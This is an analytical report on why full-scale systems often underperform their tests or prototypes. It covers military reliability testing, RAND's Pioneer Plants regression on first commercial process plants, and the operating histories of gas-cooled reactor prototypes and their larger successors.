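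Reweighting requires separate records for each condition. The National Research Council panel criticises the common practice of reporting only one pooled figure for, say, hot and mild weather. Reweighting also makes the forecast depend heavily on the conditions that testers sampled least. In the example, nearly all of the reweighted rate comes from five failures in 100 hours, a record that gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 11.7 failures per 100 hours.

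A case Ellner described to the panel shows how far reweighting can fall short. In the developmental test of a vehicle with a turret, contractor technicians operated it while it stood still and drew electricity from the base. In the operational test, soldiers drove it and ran it on its own power.

| Estimate | Turret faults as a share of the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Developmental test | 8 percent |
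| Developmental test, reweighted to expected missions | 23.9 percent |
| Operational test | 60.4 percent |

Reweighting the developmental test results to match the vehicle's expected missions closed only 15.9 of the 52.4 percentage points between the two tests, because it can only change the weight of conditions that testers have tried. Tests on a stationary vehicle don't give a failure rate for the turret on a moving one, and neither does a mission profile.

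These are shares of all failures, so they do not show how much worse the vehicle performed. If the rest of the vehicle failed as often as the reweighted estimate implied, turret faults were nearly five times as frequent as forecast, and the vehicle as a whole failed almost twice as often. If the other parts also failed more often on the move, both increases were larger. Movement, power supply and operators all changed together, so the example does not show which of them caused the extra failures. It is also a single case, which Ellner presumably chose because it was striking.

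The turret failed often enough for testers to discover the error, but a fault that causes a serious accident once in 100,000 hours would probably not appear in either test. Nobody can measure the gap for such faults by comparing the tests. The zero-failure bound also applies only to the conditions in which the equipment ran, and an untested condition can cause most failures, as happened with the turret.

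### Ways to close the gap

For test design, Ellner mainly proposed what he called balanced testing. Engineers work out how much stress of each kind the equipment will accumulate per hour of a real mission, then arrange the developmental test so that each hour imposes about the same amount. Unlike reweighting the results afterwards, this exposes the equipment to the stresses themselves, so new kinds of failure can appear. For the turret, that would have meant driving the vehicle under its own power. The National Research Council panel recommends a realistic test of the full system near the end of development, and wants officials to justify letting any system proceed if it misses its required reliability in that test. The panel concedes that deadlines and a shortage of test facilities limit how realistic contractors can make their own tests.

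Another remedy is to set the development target above the requirement, to leave room for the expected drop. Ellner attributed the drop to faults that occur in both tests but more often in the operational one, and to faults that appear only in the operational test. How much a higher target can achieve depends on which kind of fault causes the drop.

Suppose the military requires 100 hours between failures in realistic use, or 0.01 failures per hour. Suppose also that faults found in both tests cause failures 1.5 times as often in the operational test, and that faults unique to realistic use add 0.004 failures per hour. The shared faults can then cause at most 0.006 failures per hour in the operational test, or 0.004 in development. The development target must therefore be 250 hours between failures, two and a half times the requirement. If the unique faults add more than 0.01 failures per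 hour, even a system that never failed in development would miss the requirement. Ellner made the same point when he said that a system cannot do better than 100 percent in a developmental test. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, from early 2025, states that the conditions of operational tests "routinely reveal" new ways for systems to fail.

Analysts could also estimate the gap statistically, using the gaps of earlier systems of the same type as a prior distribution and updating it as test results arrive. This would be less arbitrary than choosing a safety margin by judgement, but it assumes that the new system resembles the old ones. The National Research Council panel supports research on such models but considers the problem difficult. Engineers keep changing the design between tests, so analysts have to separate the effect of new conditions from the effect of repairs. The panel discusses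 one published method, which it thinks is too limited because it adjusts only a single parameter. It adds that analysts can find out whether the models work only by comparing their predictions with reliability in the field.

The panel asked the Department of Defense to build a database recording each major system's reliability at five points: as estimated from the design alone, at delivery of the prototypes, at the first government test of the whole system, just before the operational test, and at the end of that test. The records would also cover test conditions and design methods, so that analysts could learn which development programmes tend to produce reliable equipment.

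DOT&E now wants to go further than making developmental tests more realistic. Its FY 2025 report proposes to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, so that testers collect realistic data from the start. This could reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix. But if the stages merge completely, there will be no separate results to compare, and an optimistic estimate will be harder to detect. Tests are not always realistic even now. DOT&E judged the testing adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations it assessed that year, and the problems it listed included test equipment that did not represent what the forces would use.

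### Ageing and years of service

Even a realistic operational test covers only a small part of a system's life. The National Research Council panel warns that these tests are too short to reveal metal fatigue, long exposure to the environment and other effects of age. A vehicle may meet its required mean time between failures for several weeks and then fail more and more often as its parts wear out. The test result is accurate for a new vehicle, but a buyer who applies it to the whole service life assumes, without evidence from the test, that the failure rate stays constant.

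Testers can estimate when a part will fail without waiting for a breakdown, by measuring how much tread a tyre has lost or how far a gun barrel has worn. They can also run parts under extra stress to age them faster. Both methods rely on extrapolation, and an accelerated test also needs a model to translate results from extreme use to ordinary use. The panel wants outside experts to review such tests when an important decision depends on them.

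The panel expects other faults to appear only in service, because field use stresses equipment in ways that no test planner foresaw. Changes of supplier or manufacturing method can also make later units less reliable than the ones that passed the test. The panel therefore recommends that the services collect reliability data on every system after they deploy it, and that manufacturers use the data to correct faults and plan the next system.

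## What predicted the output of first commercial process plants

Military equipment hardly changes between developmental and operational tests, but a chemical company that moves from a pilot to a full-scale plant may change the size, equipment and raw material all at once. The pilot's record therefore leaves more uncertainty about how the full-scale plant will perform. RAND's Pioneer Plants Study, which Merrow and colleagues published in 1981, examined why some first commercial plants reached their planned output and others fell short. The team gathered data on the early output of completed plants and looked for features, known before construction, that were associated with good or bad results, rather than comparing each plant with its own pilot.

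The US government was then preparing to subsidise plants that would make fuel from coal and oil shale, but too few such plants existed for a statistical study. In ten energy projects that the RAND team had examined earlier, companies had completed only four plants, and three of those performed poorly. The team therefore studied chemical, oil and minerals plants with similar features.

### Planned and actual output

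Thirty-four firms supplied about 400 items of data on each of 44 plants in the United States and Canada, 43 of which had usable output records. For each of those 43, Merrow and colleagues calculated the average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up as a percentage of design capacity. They left out the first six months because plants normally need repairs and adjustments then.

Financial plans for process plants usually assumed output of 85 to 95 percent of design capacity. The 43 plants averaged 72 percent, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and 22 of them fell short of 85 percent. Ten produced no more than half of their design capacity. Owners later permanently lowered the rated capacity of many of these ten, and most reported losing money on them.

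A shortfall in output is expensive because much of the cost of such a plant is capital the owner has already spent. In RAND's example, a $1.6 billion shale-oil plant running at 85 percent of capacity could earn a 15 percent return by selling oil at less than $40 a barrel. At 50 percent of capacity, it would need more than $60 a barrel for the same return. If it ran at 30 percent for its first three years, it would need more than $50 even if it ran at 90 percent for the remaining 17 years of its life.

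The nine plants in which every process step had already worked commercially averaged 94 percent of design capacity, while the 34 plants with at least one step that had not averaged 66 percent.

### Four features that predicted output

To separate the effects of several features, the team used multiple regression, which estimates how much output changes with each feature when the others stay fixed. Their equation gives output in months 7 to 12 as a percentage of design capacity:

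output = 85.77 − 9.69 × (number of new steps) + 0.33 × (percentage of heat and mass balances known) − 4.12 × (waste-handling difficulty, 0 to 5) − 17.91 (only if the plant processes solids)

A step is a part of the plant that carries out a chemical or physical change, and it is new if no commercial plant has used its technology before. Each new step lowers the predicted output by almost ten points. The number of new steps predicted output better than their share of all the steps or of the capital cost. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to the steps in a process plant being linked in a chain, so that one failure can stop the whole plant. If each new step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and proven steps never failed, a plant with two new steps would run 81 percent of the time and one with four would run 66 percent, however many proven steps they had. The data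 are consistent with this explanation, because the total number of steps made no difference once the team had accounted for the number of new ones.

Heat and mass balances are equations for the energy and material that flow into and out of each step, and engineers need them to size every piece of equipment. The variable is the percentage of these equations that engineers could base on data from earlier commercial plants rather than on theory. Going from none to all of them adds 33 points to predicted output, more than three new steps subtract. The RAND team was surprised by the strength of this effect and suspects that it reflects where in the chain the new technology is. If only the last of ten steps is new, engineers know nearly all the flows in advance, but if the first is new, they have to make assumptions about what reaches the other nine.

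The waste-handling figure is the company engineers' rating of how much trouble they had with waste during development. It is the hardest of the four to interpret because it could reflect new technology or some other characteristic of the process. When the team later used the scale on projects still in development, engineers rarely disagreed by more than one point. A one-point difference changes the prediction by only about four percentage points.

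Solids plants are those whose main raw material or main product is solid. The 15 in the sample averaged 49 percent of design capacity, compared with 84 percent for the 28 liquids and gas plants. Some of this gap comes from the other variables. Engineers knew only 26 percent of the balances for the solids plants, compared with 69 percent for the rest. In the equation, that difference accounts for about 14 points and the solids themselves account for about 18.

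Two hypothetical plants show how the terms combine. Each has two new steps and a waste-handling difficulty of 2.

| Term | Liquids plant, 50 percent of balances known | Solids plant, 25 percent of balances known |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 85.77 | 85.77 |
| Two new steps | −19.38 | −19.38 |
| Known balances | +16.50 | +8.25 |
| Waste-handling difficulty | −8.24 | −8.24 |
| Solids | 0 | −17.91 |
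| Predicted output | about 75 percent | about 48 percent |

The 26-point difference is large compared with the equation's standard error of about 9 points. The liquids plant would reach 85 percent if engineers knew roughly 81 percent of the balances, but the solids plant would reach only 73 percent even if they knew all of them.

### What a pilot contributes

In the equation, a step counts as proven, and a balance as known, only if the evidence comes from a commercial plant, so pilot results do not improve the predicted performance. Merrow and colleagues doubt that even a "semi-works" plant, an intermediate stage short of full commercial size, is a sound basis for predicting commercial performance. They recommend that a demonstration plant use equipment the same size as the commercial plant's.

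Output had almost no correlation with a plant's capacity (0.09) or its capital cost (0.07), so large plants did about as well as small ones. This does not necessarily conflict with the team's advice, because a large plant may be only slightly bigger than one its owner already runs. The team asked firms how much larger each plant was than earlier units, but its results on output cover only the plant's own size. The finding therefore does not show that engineers can safely project from a pilot to a plant a hundred times larger, and it may not hold for reactors.

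The team also found no direct link between firms' pilots and the later output of their plants. Missing data weakened the search, and the records could hide a real benefit because companies tend to reserve pilots for processes that are hard to design without one. If a pilot raised a difficult plant's output from 50 to 70 percent, and easier plants reached 70 percent without one, the two groups would have the same output.

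A first commercial plant is better evidence about the second, because it turns new steps into proven ones and supplies measured balances. In the liquids example, counting the two new steps as proven raises the predicted output from 75 to 94 percent, before any gain from better balances. The RAND team warns that owners get this benefit only if they wait to see how the first plant runs, pass on what they learn, and avoid unnecessary improvements in the next design.

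Companies in the sample frequently introduced several new steps together in a first plant when they could have introduced each one alone. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988) later advised sponsors of very large projects to question whether new technology was essential.

### Solids plants and the case for larger pilots

*A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology* (Merrow, 1986) traced the poor output of solids plants mainly to physical and mechanical problems, such as abrasion and materials handling, and less to the chemistry. A small test that confirms the chemistry can easily miss these problems. New plants did not tend to perform better than old ones.

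Timothy Bell, an engineer at the chemical company DuPont, notes in *Challenges in the scale-up of particulate processes* (2005) that laboratory researchers often filter material through paper, dry it on trays and move it by hand, which gives unrealistically good results. Crystals also break as they pass through a plant, and a later step may be unable to separate the fine fragments from water. A pilot tank may be a tenth as wide as the commercial one, but the particles inside it are the same size, so engineers cannot shrink everything in proportion.

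A process that runs well in a pilot plant can still have problems that appear only at full scale. Johanson (1990), in *How to avoid building a full-scale pilot plant*, observes that solids in a full-scale plant press together harder and may undergo sudden temperature changes, so material that flowed in the pilot can stop flowing. He recommends measuring how the material flows under full-scale conditions.

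According to Bell, Merrow's later publications make a strong case for a large pilot that includes every step and uses the same components as the final plant. Such a pilot would keep the design nearly constant and show how each step affects the next. Bell also accepts heat and mass balances from a pilot, while the 1981 equation uses only commercial data. Both positions could be right if small, partial pilots add little and large, complete ones add a lot, but the 1981 results do not separate the two kinds of pilot.

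Bell suggests that companies still skip pilots because many engineers have never read this research, some believe they can beat the average, and managers fear a pilot will take too long. A pilot can take many months and cost millions of dollars. Bell thinks skipping one to save time often backfires, because a slow full-scale start-up can take as long as the pilot would have and cost far more.

McNulty's 1998 analysis of 41 mining and inorganic-chemical projects provides some evidence on results. *Scaleup Issues from Bench to Pilot* (Gertenbach and Cooper, 2009) summarises his four groups of projects.

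| Number of projects | Result | Typical pilot testing |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Over 90 percent of design capacity within six months, nearly 100 percent within a year | Thorough for the risky steps |
| 5 | About 90 percent after nearly two years | Incomplete, or done with unrepresentative samples |
| 6 | About 80 percent after two years | Very limited, or with important steps left out |
| 7 | Three closed within three years of start-up | If any, meant to generate product and not to confirm how the process worked |

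The pattern fits Merrow's advice but does not isolate the effect of pilot testing. The most successful projects also used mature technology and equipment of a familiar size, while many of the others had prototype equipment or a rushed schedule as well as weak pilot testing. McNulty grouped the projects by their results and then looked for common traits, so the summary does not show how many well-piloted projects failed. Gertenbach and Cooper work for a company that designs and runs pilot plants, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

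A pilot can also perform worse than the commercial plant. Gertenbach and Cooper point out that narrow pipes and small valves clog easily, and that washing solids in a series of settling tanks, a common method, is extremely difficult at pilot scale. A pilot's frequent stoppages may therefore be due to its small size and disappear at full scale. Engineers can make a better forecast if they know why the pilot stopped, and not only its availability.

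### Improvement after the first year

The RAND team asked firms for 30 months of output data, but many could supply only 12. Merrow and colleagues did not consider this a serious loss. They thought output might rise slightly after the first year as operators improved their methods, but that a plant still working badly at month 12 had problems its owner could fix only with substantial new investment. This view rested mostly on judgement, because the team had few longer records to test it against.

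Their account of the first year is also inconsistent. They say output averaged about 63 percent in months 7 to 9 and was only marginally higher in months 10 to 12, which is incompatible with the 72 percent average for those six months. The 63 percent is probably the mistake, because the 72 percent agrees with the separate averages for plants with and without new steps.

A later RAND review suggests a longer period of improvement. In *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, Hess (1985) concluded that owners of innovative process plants usually need four or five years to overcome the main performance problems. This is compatible with the 1981 claim if owners spend those years paying to rebuild faulty parts, but not if operators achieve most of the improvement through practice and small adjustments.

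Output can keep rising after month 12. Five of McNulty's projects took nearly two years to reach about 90 percent, though the summary does not include how much their owners spent to get there. The equation therefore forecasts output only for the second half of the first year and does not give buyers an estimate of lifetime output.

### How far the equation can be trusted

The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in output among the 43 plants and predicts output to within ten points for 32 of them. But Merrow and colleagues derived it from these same plants and selected its four variables from at least 26 candidates, so some of the close fit may be due to chance. They checked that the variables did not overlap too much and that no single plant dominated the result, but they report no test on plants outside the sample.

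The equation is also unreliable at the extremes. For a liquids plant with no new steps, no waste difficulty and all its balances known, it predicts 119 percent of design capacity. The nine plants without new steps averaged only 94 percent, although some plants do exceed their design capacity. For a solids plant with five new steps, no known balances and the highest waste rating, the equation predicts slightly less than zero.

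The sample also has weaknesses. Firms volunteered and had the final say over which plants to include, though RAND asked them not to choose a plant solely because its cost or output had differed from expectations. RAND also wanted plants with new technology, so 72 percent is not an average for the whole industry. Firms supplied the data after the plants had started up, so engineers who remembered trouble with a plant may have given its waste handling a worse rating, which would make that variable look more predictive than it was. Confidentiality agreements kept the figures for individual plants private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. The study also did not measure accidents.

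Later data support the direction of the effects better than their size. Bell reports two further analyses by Merrow. In the earlier one, of 37 plants, those that processed raw solids such as ore reached less than 40 percent of design capacity in their first year. In the later one, of 508 plants from 1996 to 1998, raw-solids plants reached 77 percent but still did worse than liquids and gas plants. Merrow's later publications still linked new steps and poor knowledge of balances to worse start-ups.

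Bell cautions that the newer plants may have contained less new technology, so the rise from 40 to 77 percent does not prove that companies had learned to handle solids. *Particle Design*, a more recent conference abstract, argues that not enough has changed in more than 30 years. Either way, a forecaster who applied the 1981 numbers to a modern plant could be far too pessimistic.

RAND soon promoted the equation as a forecasting tool. *Pioneer Plants Study User's Manual* (Horvath, 1983) explained how to apply it to a new plant. *An Analysis of the Cost, Schedule, and Performance* (Hess, Hayashi and colleagues, 1983) used the method on SRC-I, a proposed coal-processing plant. *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology* (Hess, Merrow and Pei, 1987) tried it on a new type of power station that would generate electricity by passing hot, electrically conducting gas through a magnetic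 field. Hess, Merrow and Pei found the results reasonable, but concluded that making the method more applicable to advanced power plants would require data from four to six such projects and further statistical work. Only comparing a forecast with the finished plant's output could test the equation.

Plants that make fuel from wood or crop waste have several of the features that lowered output in RAND's sample. They take in solids, and their raw material varies with harvest time, growing area and storage, which makes the balances harder to know in advance. Gertenbach and Cooper describe how researchers often develop a fermentation process on pure sugar, then find that impurities in real wood extract slow the organisms or let competing microbes in. A pilot run only on pure sugar would miss these problems.

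RAND's four variables are a useful checklist for such a plant, but their weights need recalculating. Merrow and colleagues recommended that companies do this with records from their own plants. The results would show whether a new step still reduces output by ten percentage points or now has a much smaller effect.

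## How prototype reactors compared with the larger plants that followed

Reactor histories make it possible to compare a large plant with its own prototype, which RAND's study of process plants did not do. The United States, Germany and China each built a small high-temperature gas-cooled reactor and then a much larger one on the same principles.

The American reactors, Peach Bottom and Fort St. Vrain, held their fuel in fixed graphite elements. The German and Chinese reactors are pebble-bed designs, in which graphite balls a little larger than golf balls contain the fuel and move slowly down through the core. Germany's prototype was the AVR at Jülich, and its successor was the Thorium High-Temperature Reactor (THTR). China's prototype was HTR-10, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its successor was HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in Shandong.

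### Output of the three gas-cooled pairs

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps official output records for the world's power reactors. Its *Glossary of Terms in PRIS Reports* treats "load factor" as another name for capacity factor. The IAEA also publishes an operation factor, the share of hours a plant was on line, however little power it produced.

The figures below come from three works. *The checkered operational history of high-temperature gas-cooled reactors* (Ramana, 2016) takes its load factors for the American and German plants from the IAEA. *High Temperature Gas Reactors* (Longoni, Gates and Mcdowell, 2015), a review by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory for the American nuclear regulator, gathers figures from papers about the plants. The HTR-PM figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1*.

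| Plant | Electrical size | Commercial operation | Recorded output | Main cause of lost output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom 1 (prototype) | 40 MW | 1967–1974 | Capacity factor 75 percent overall; IAEA load factor 55.9 percent in 1973 and 57.9 percent in 1974 | Failed fuel and planned research shutdowns |
| Fort St. Vrain | 330 MW | 1979–1989 | IAEA load factor 15.2 percent | Moisture in the reactor |
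| AVR (prototype) | 15 MW | 1969–1988 | IAEA load factor 62 percent; availability 66.4 percent | A steam-generator leak and planned experiments |
| THTR | 300 MW | 1987–1988 | IAEA load factor 41.3 percent | No single cause reported |
| HTR-10 (prototype) | 2.5 MW | None; research use since 2000 | No figure found | Not reported |
| HTR-PM | 200 MW | Since December 2023 | Load factor 15.6 percent in 2024 and 43.8 percent in 2025, for a rating of 150 MW | Not reported |

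Fort St. Vrain and THTR both produced a much smaller share of their potential output than their prototypes did. HTR-PM's share has also been low, but there is no figure for its prototype, HTR-10, to compare it with. Longoni and colleagues report only that limited information suggested HTR-10 had good availability.

The table omits Peach Bottom's reported 88 percent because writers disagree about what it measures. According to Longoni and colleagues, it is a capacity factor that excludes planned research shutdowns, and the overall figure was 75 percent. Both figures can be right if research shutdowns took up about 15 percent of the period, since 0.75 ÷ 0.88 is about 0.85.

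The dates of the fuel failures also suggest that the 88 percent leaves something out. By Ramana's account, the operators shut the plant down in October 1969 with 78 failed fuel elements, replaced the entire core and restarted in July 1970. An availability of 88 percent over 89 months of commercial operation allows about 11 months of stoppages. The core replacement would have used up nine of them, leaving two for everything else, including two shutdowns in 1968 to remove failed fuel. (Longoni and colleagues have the first core running until June 1970, which would make the stoppage much shorter.)

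The 88 percent therefore cannot be compared with Fort St. Vrain's load factor, which excludes nothing after July 1979. Even the 75 percent is nearly five times Fort St. Vrain's figure.

### What failed at Fort St. Vrain

Fort St. Vrain reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in January 1974, but its owner did not declare it commercial until July 1979. The 15.2 percent load factor excludes those five and a half years, so it overstates the plant's performance. The load factor in its best year was 28.1 percent.

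*Fort Saint Vrain Gas Cooled Reactor Operational Experience* (Copinger and Moses, 2003) reviews eight years of monthly reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory wrote about the plant for the regulator. It describes Fort St. Vrain and Peach Bottom as "very different". Two of the main differences it lists, the helium circulators and the fuel elements, caused much of Fort St. Vrain's lost output.

Peach Bottom's circulators had oil-lubricated bearings, so they could not have shown how Fort St. Vrain's water-lubricated bearings would leak. Once water got into the helium, the operators struggled to remove it because the vessel had no drain at the bottom, the insulation soaked up water and released it later, and the helium purification system could handle only small amounts.

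About 100 kg of oil leaked from the circulator bearings into the prototype reactor at Peach Bottom and left carbon deposits on metal surfaces. The lubricant at the larger Colorado plant was water, which has different effects, but in both cases the lubricant got into the helium. The oil leak gave some warning of the problem, but too late to influence the larger plant. Construction in Colorado had begun in 1968, and concern about the oil arose around 1970, near the end of the life of Peach Bottom's first core.

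The other fault was in the core. Peach Bottom had used long, tube-shaped fuel elements, while Fort St. Vrain had 1,482 hexagonal graphite blocks standing in 247 columns. In November 1977, temperatures in parts of the core began to rise and fall. Beck and Pincock report 37 such episodes over nearly two and a half years, at power levels between 30 and 70 percent. Most likely, helium pressure and uneven heating pushed and bent the columns, shifting them slightly and changing the gaps between them, which altered the flow of helium.

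The fluctuations lasted only about 100 hours in total, but the operators could not safely go to full power until they understood them. In late 1979 engineers fitted 84 devices that held neighbouring columns together at the top, and the fluctuations stopped. The plant first ran at its rated power in November 1981, almost eight years after it reached criticality. Peach Bottom had no stacked columns of blocks, so running it longer could not have revealed this fault.

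Fort St. Vrain finally closed because of cracked steam headers. This case fits the pattern less well, because Peach Bottom also had steam generators, and they ran for seven years without a leak. The headers at Fort St. Vrain cracked after longer service and in a different design.

Regulatory limits, as well as equipment problems, kept the plant's output low. In 1987, after tightening its fire-protection rules, the regulator limited the plant to 35 percent power while engineers reassessed how they would cool the reactor after a fire. Some limit on power remained until the plant closed.

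### What failed at THTR

Germany's THTR had six circulators driven by electric motors, and according to Longoni and colleagues, they never required a reactor shutdown. Larger circulators therefore did not inevitably fail, which suggests that Fort St. Vrain's circulator trouble came more from unusual bearings than from size.

Many of THTR's pebbles broke, apparently when operators pushed control rods forcefully into the pebble bed. In the prototype, AVR, the control rods moved inside graphite columns and did not touch the pebbles, so 20 years of operation gave no information about this kind of breakage. A broken pebble probably jammed in a THTR feed pipe in 1985 and delayed the plant's start. Pebbles also moved through the centre of THTR's core faster than experiments had predicted, and through the outer parts more slowly.

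AVR had also produced graphite dust, with estimates ranging from 46 to 200 kg over its lifetime. Yet Ramana reports that THTR's designers had not expected such a problem. THTR produced about 16 kg for each year at full power, and one attempt to remove the dust released low levels of radioactive material beyond the site.

THTR's designers again had limited time to learn from AVR. Construction of THTR began in 1971, two years after AVR entered commercial operation. AVR's worst breakdown came in 1978, when most of THTR's design was presumably settled. A hole of one to three square millimetres in a steam generator let about 27 tons of water into the reactor, and repairing the leak and removing the water took 15 months.

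THTR's output figure of 41.3 percent is weak evidence about its equipment because the plant operated so briefly. During a planned shutdown in 1988, inspectors found 35 defective bolts out of about 2,600. Engineers concluded that the plant could keep running safely, but its owners and the government could not agree on who would bear the financial risk. The operating company's share of any losses was due to rise from 10 to 30 percent after three years, and the fuel manufacturer had stopped production. Longoni and colleagues give higher output figures, 61 percent for 1987 and 52 percent for 1988, and call this fair reliability, but do not say which measure they used.

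### The temperature inside AVR

AVR had the best load factor of the four American and German plants, and it ran for over two decades. A report written just after it closed, summarised by Beck and Pincock, described its components as in good condition after almost 17 years and suitable for much longer use. These records gave no indication that parts of the core had been much hotter than engineers had calculated.

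The core contained no thermometers, because the pebbles moved through it. To measure temperatures, the operators sent in special graphite balls containing wires of different alloys, which melted at different temperatures between 600 and 1,280 °C, and checked which wires had melted when the balls came out. In one test, according to Ramana, about 20 percent of the balls had exceeded 1,280 °C. Since that was the highest melting point, the test could not show how much hotter they had been.

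Ramana describes this as more than 300 °C above the system's design temperature of 950 °C. That comparison probably overstates the error, because 950 °C was the temperature of the helium as it left the core, and fuel has to be hotter than the gas it heats. The fair comparison is with the highest fuel temperature that engineers had calculated. The test still shows that some helium and fuel reached temperatures the engineers' models had not predicted.

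The German researcher Rainer Moormann reassessed AVR's operation while the reactor was being decommissioned. As Beck and Pincock report, he concluded that more metallic fission products, such as radioactive caesium and strontium, had escaped from the fuel than the models predicted. These metals can pass slowly through the fuel coatings during years of normal operation if temperatures are too high. Much of the escaped material had settled on graphite dust, which could carry it out of the reactor if the helium circuit burst. Moormann expected earlier safety studies of pebble-bed reactors to prove too optimistic.

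The finding does not show that AVR was close to an accident. In heating tests, coated fuel of a later type released very little radioactivity at about 1,600 °C. Other experiments at AVR showed that the reactor stabilised itself after a loss of cooling, even without its control rods. But the later safety case depended on fuel temperature, which AVR's output record did not reflect, because a plant can generate electricity for years with fuel that is too hot, as long as the fuel does not break down badly enough to force a shutdown.

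### HTR-PM's first two years

China waited longer between prototype and successor than the United States or Germany had. Its prototype, HTR-10, reached full power in 2003, and construction of the larger HTR-PM began in December 2012. Around 2015, the builders expected HTR-PM to enter commercial operation in 2017, but it did not do so until December 2023.

The increase in size was also the largest of the three. HTR-10 produces 10 MW of heat, while HTR-PM has two reactors designed for 250 MW each. The core's height grew from 2 to 11 metres, and the steam pressure almost quadrupled. The two reactors share a single turbine, an arrangement that engineers could not test on HTR-10. The operator also changed. Tsinghua's nuclear institute, which built HTR-10, leads the research for HTR-PM but owns only 20 percent of it, and the power company China Huaneng owns the largest share, according to World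 Nuclear News' *China's demonstration HTR-PM reaches full power*.

HTR-PM delivered 206 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity in 2024 and 576 GWh in 2025. The published load factors for those years, 15.6 and 43.8 percent, use a rating of 150 MW. With the design rating of 200 MW, they would be 12 and 33 percent. The World Nuclear Association does not explain the lower rating.

The operation factor moved in the other direction.

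| Year | Share of hours on line | Average output while on line | Output as a share of 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72 percent | 33 MW | 12 percent |
| 2025 | 52 percent | 127 MW | 33 percent |

In 2024 the plant was on line most of the time but usually at very low power. In 2025 it ran for fewer hours but produced nearly three times as much energy, so hours on line alone are a poor measure of its performance. The figures do not show whether faults, tests or regulatory limits caused the low output, so they cannot yet show which parts of the plant HTR-10 had failed to test.

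HTR-PM has produced better evidence on passive cooling. Modern Power Systems reports that operators tested each reactor at 200 MW of heat by stopping power generation and letting the reactor cool down by itself. That was 20 times the heat output of HTR-10, though only 80 percent of each reactor's rating. The tests did not cover the problems with leaks, corrosion and dust that built up over years in the older plants.

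### Pairs of other reactor types

In Canada, performance fell with the first increase in size and recovered with the second. The Nuclear Power Demonstration reactor, which produced about 20 MW, ran from 1962 to 1987. Douglas Point was ten times as large and performed poorly, partly because it leaked heavy water. It closed in 1984. The first four units at Pickering, of about 500 MW each, started between 1971 and 1973 and soon ranked among the most productive reactors in the world.

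Pickering's early success after Douglas Point's poor performance shows that a larger plant can do better than its predecessor. Construction at Pickering began in 1966, the year Douglas Point reached criticality, so the owner committed to the larger plant before Douglas Point had built up an operating record. Pickering's success did not last. In 1983 a pressure tube, one of the pipes that hold the fuel, burst in unit 2, and the owner later replaced the tubes in all four units.

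France's Phénix and Superphénix reactors both used liquid sodium as coolant. Phénix, of about 250 MW, had run fairly well for over a decade when the 1,200 MW Superphénix joined the grid in 1986. Superphénix generated less than a tenth of its potential output before it shut down permanently at the end of 1996. It had a sodium leak in a fuel-storage tank and other faults, but licensing and political disputes also kept it idle for long periods, so its low output wasn't due to equipment problems alone.

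Japan's Joyo is an experimental reactor that produces no electricity, so it could not test the steam generators or turbine of its 280 MW successor, Monju. But Monju failed in a sodium pipe, and Joyo has those too. The flow made a thermometer housing in the pipe vibrate until it broke, and sodium leaked out and burned in December 1995, a few months after the plant first supplied power. Monju hardly ran again, and the government decided in 2016 to dismantle it. Having the same kind of system in a prototype therefore does not rule out a failure in one badly shaped component of the larger plant.

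Vibration also caused trouble in Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors, which use carbon dioxide instead of helium. Their prototype at Windscale produced 32 MW, and the 14 reactors that followed produced about 600 MW each. Beck and Pincock report that the flow of dense gas caused severe vibration that test rigs outside a reactor could not easily reveal.

### Ramana's forecast and the replies to it

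Ramana uses the history of gas-cooled reactors to predict how future ones will perform. He argues that they are prone to many kinds of small failure, such as water or oil leaks, dust and broken fuel, and that this makes them poor investments. His evidence includes Britain's Dragon test reactor, where engineers had to replace all six heat exchangers within four years because of corrosion, although tests before start-up had given "reassuring results".

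A 2015 presentation on the economics of a new gas-cooled reactor assumed a load factor of 95 percent. By his calculation, the reactor's electricity would cost over 40 percent more if it instead matched AVR's 62 percent, and a working life of 20 years instead of 60 would add about 15 percent. This type of reactor has never come close to a load factor of 95 percent, so a seller who assumes one should have to justify it.

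Ramana goes further than his evidence when he treats the old figures as a guide to the new plants' likely performance. AVR was an experimental reactor, and its tests reduced its output throughout its life. He also compares Peach Bottom's last two years with the 2014 average for all American reactors, 92.4 percent, when operators had decades of experience. It would be fairer to compare Peach Bottom with the first few light-water reactors in their early years.

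Some of the faults in gas-cooled reactors occurred in conventional equipment rather than the nuclear technology, a point made in the reactors' defence. Fort St. Vrain's main turbine was close to a standard model, and a fire in 1987 started when hydraulic oil from a valve leaked onto a hot steam pipe. But the circulators and the shifting core were part of the reactor. The location of a fault makes no difference to electricity customers, and a conventional fault can also affect the reactor. The 1987 fire damaged cables, and the plant had no forced cooling for about 12 minutes.

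Supporters also say that engineers can correct the faults, and in some cases they did. The devices fitted to Fort St. Vrain's core ended the temperature fluctuations, and THTR's circulators worked. Idaho National Laboratory's *Summary of Planned Implementation for the HTGR Lessons Learned* (2011) describes how a proposed American reactor would avoid each of the old plants' problems. To address the moisture problem, the designers dropped water-lubricated bearings, added a drain at the bottom of the vessel and planned to place steam generators below the core.

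These changes are sensible, but nobody built that reactor, so there is no operating record to show whether they would have worked. The laboratory listed no research on the integrity of the new bearings. An expert panel on moisture had also left many possible accident sequences unexamined because the design lacked detail. Removing a known fault improves a design, but each replacement part starts with no operating record in that plant.

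### How far the safety record supports the reactors

Longoni and colleagues conclude that the small plants ran reliably and some larger ones had poor availability, but that safety and radiation exposure were considerably better than at light-water reactors. In 1985, a year of heavy repairs, Fort St. Vrain's workers received a combined dose of 35 person-rem, compared with averages of 425 at pressurised-water reactors and 800 at boiling-water reactors. Their combined dose did not exceed 3 person-rem in any other year from 1980 to 1988.

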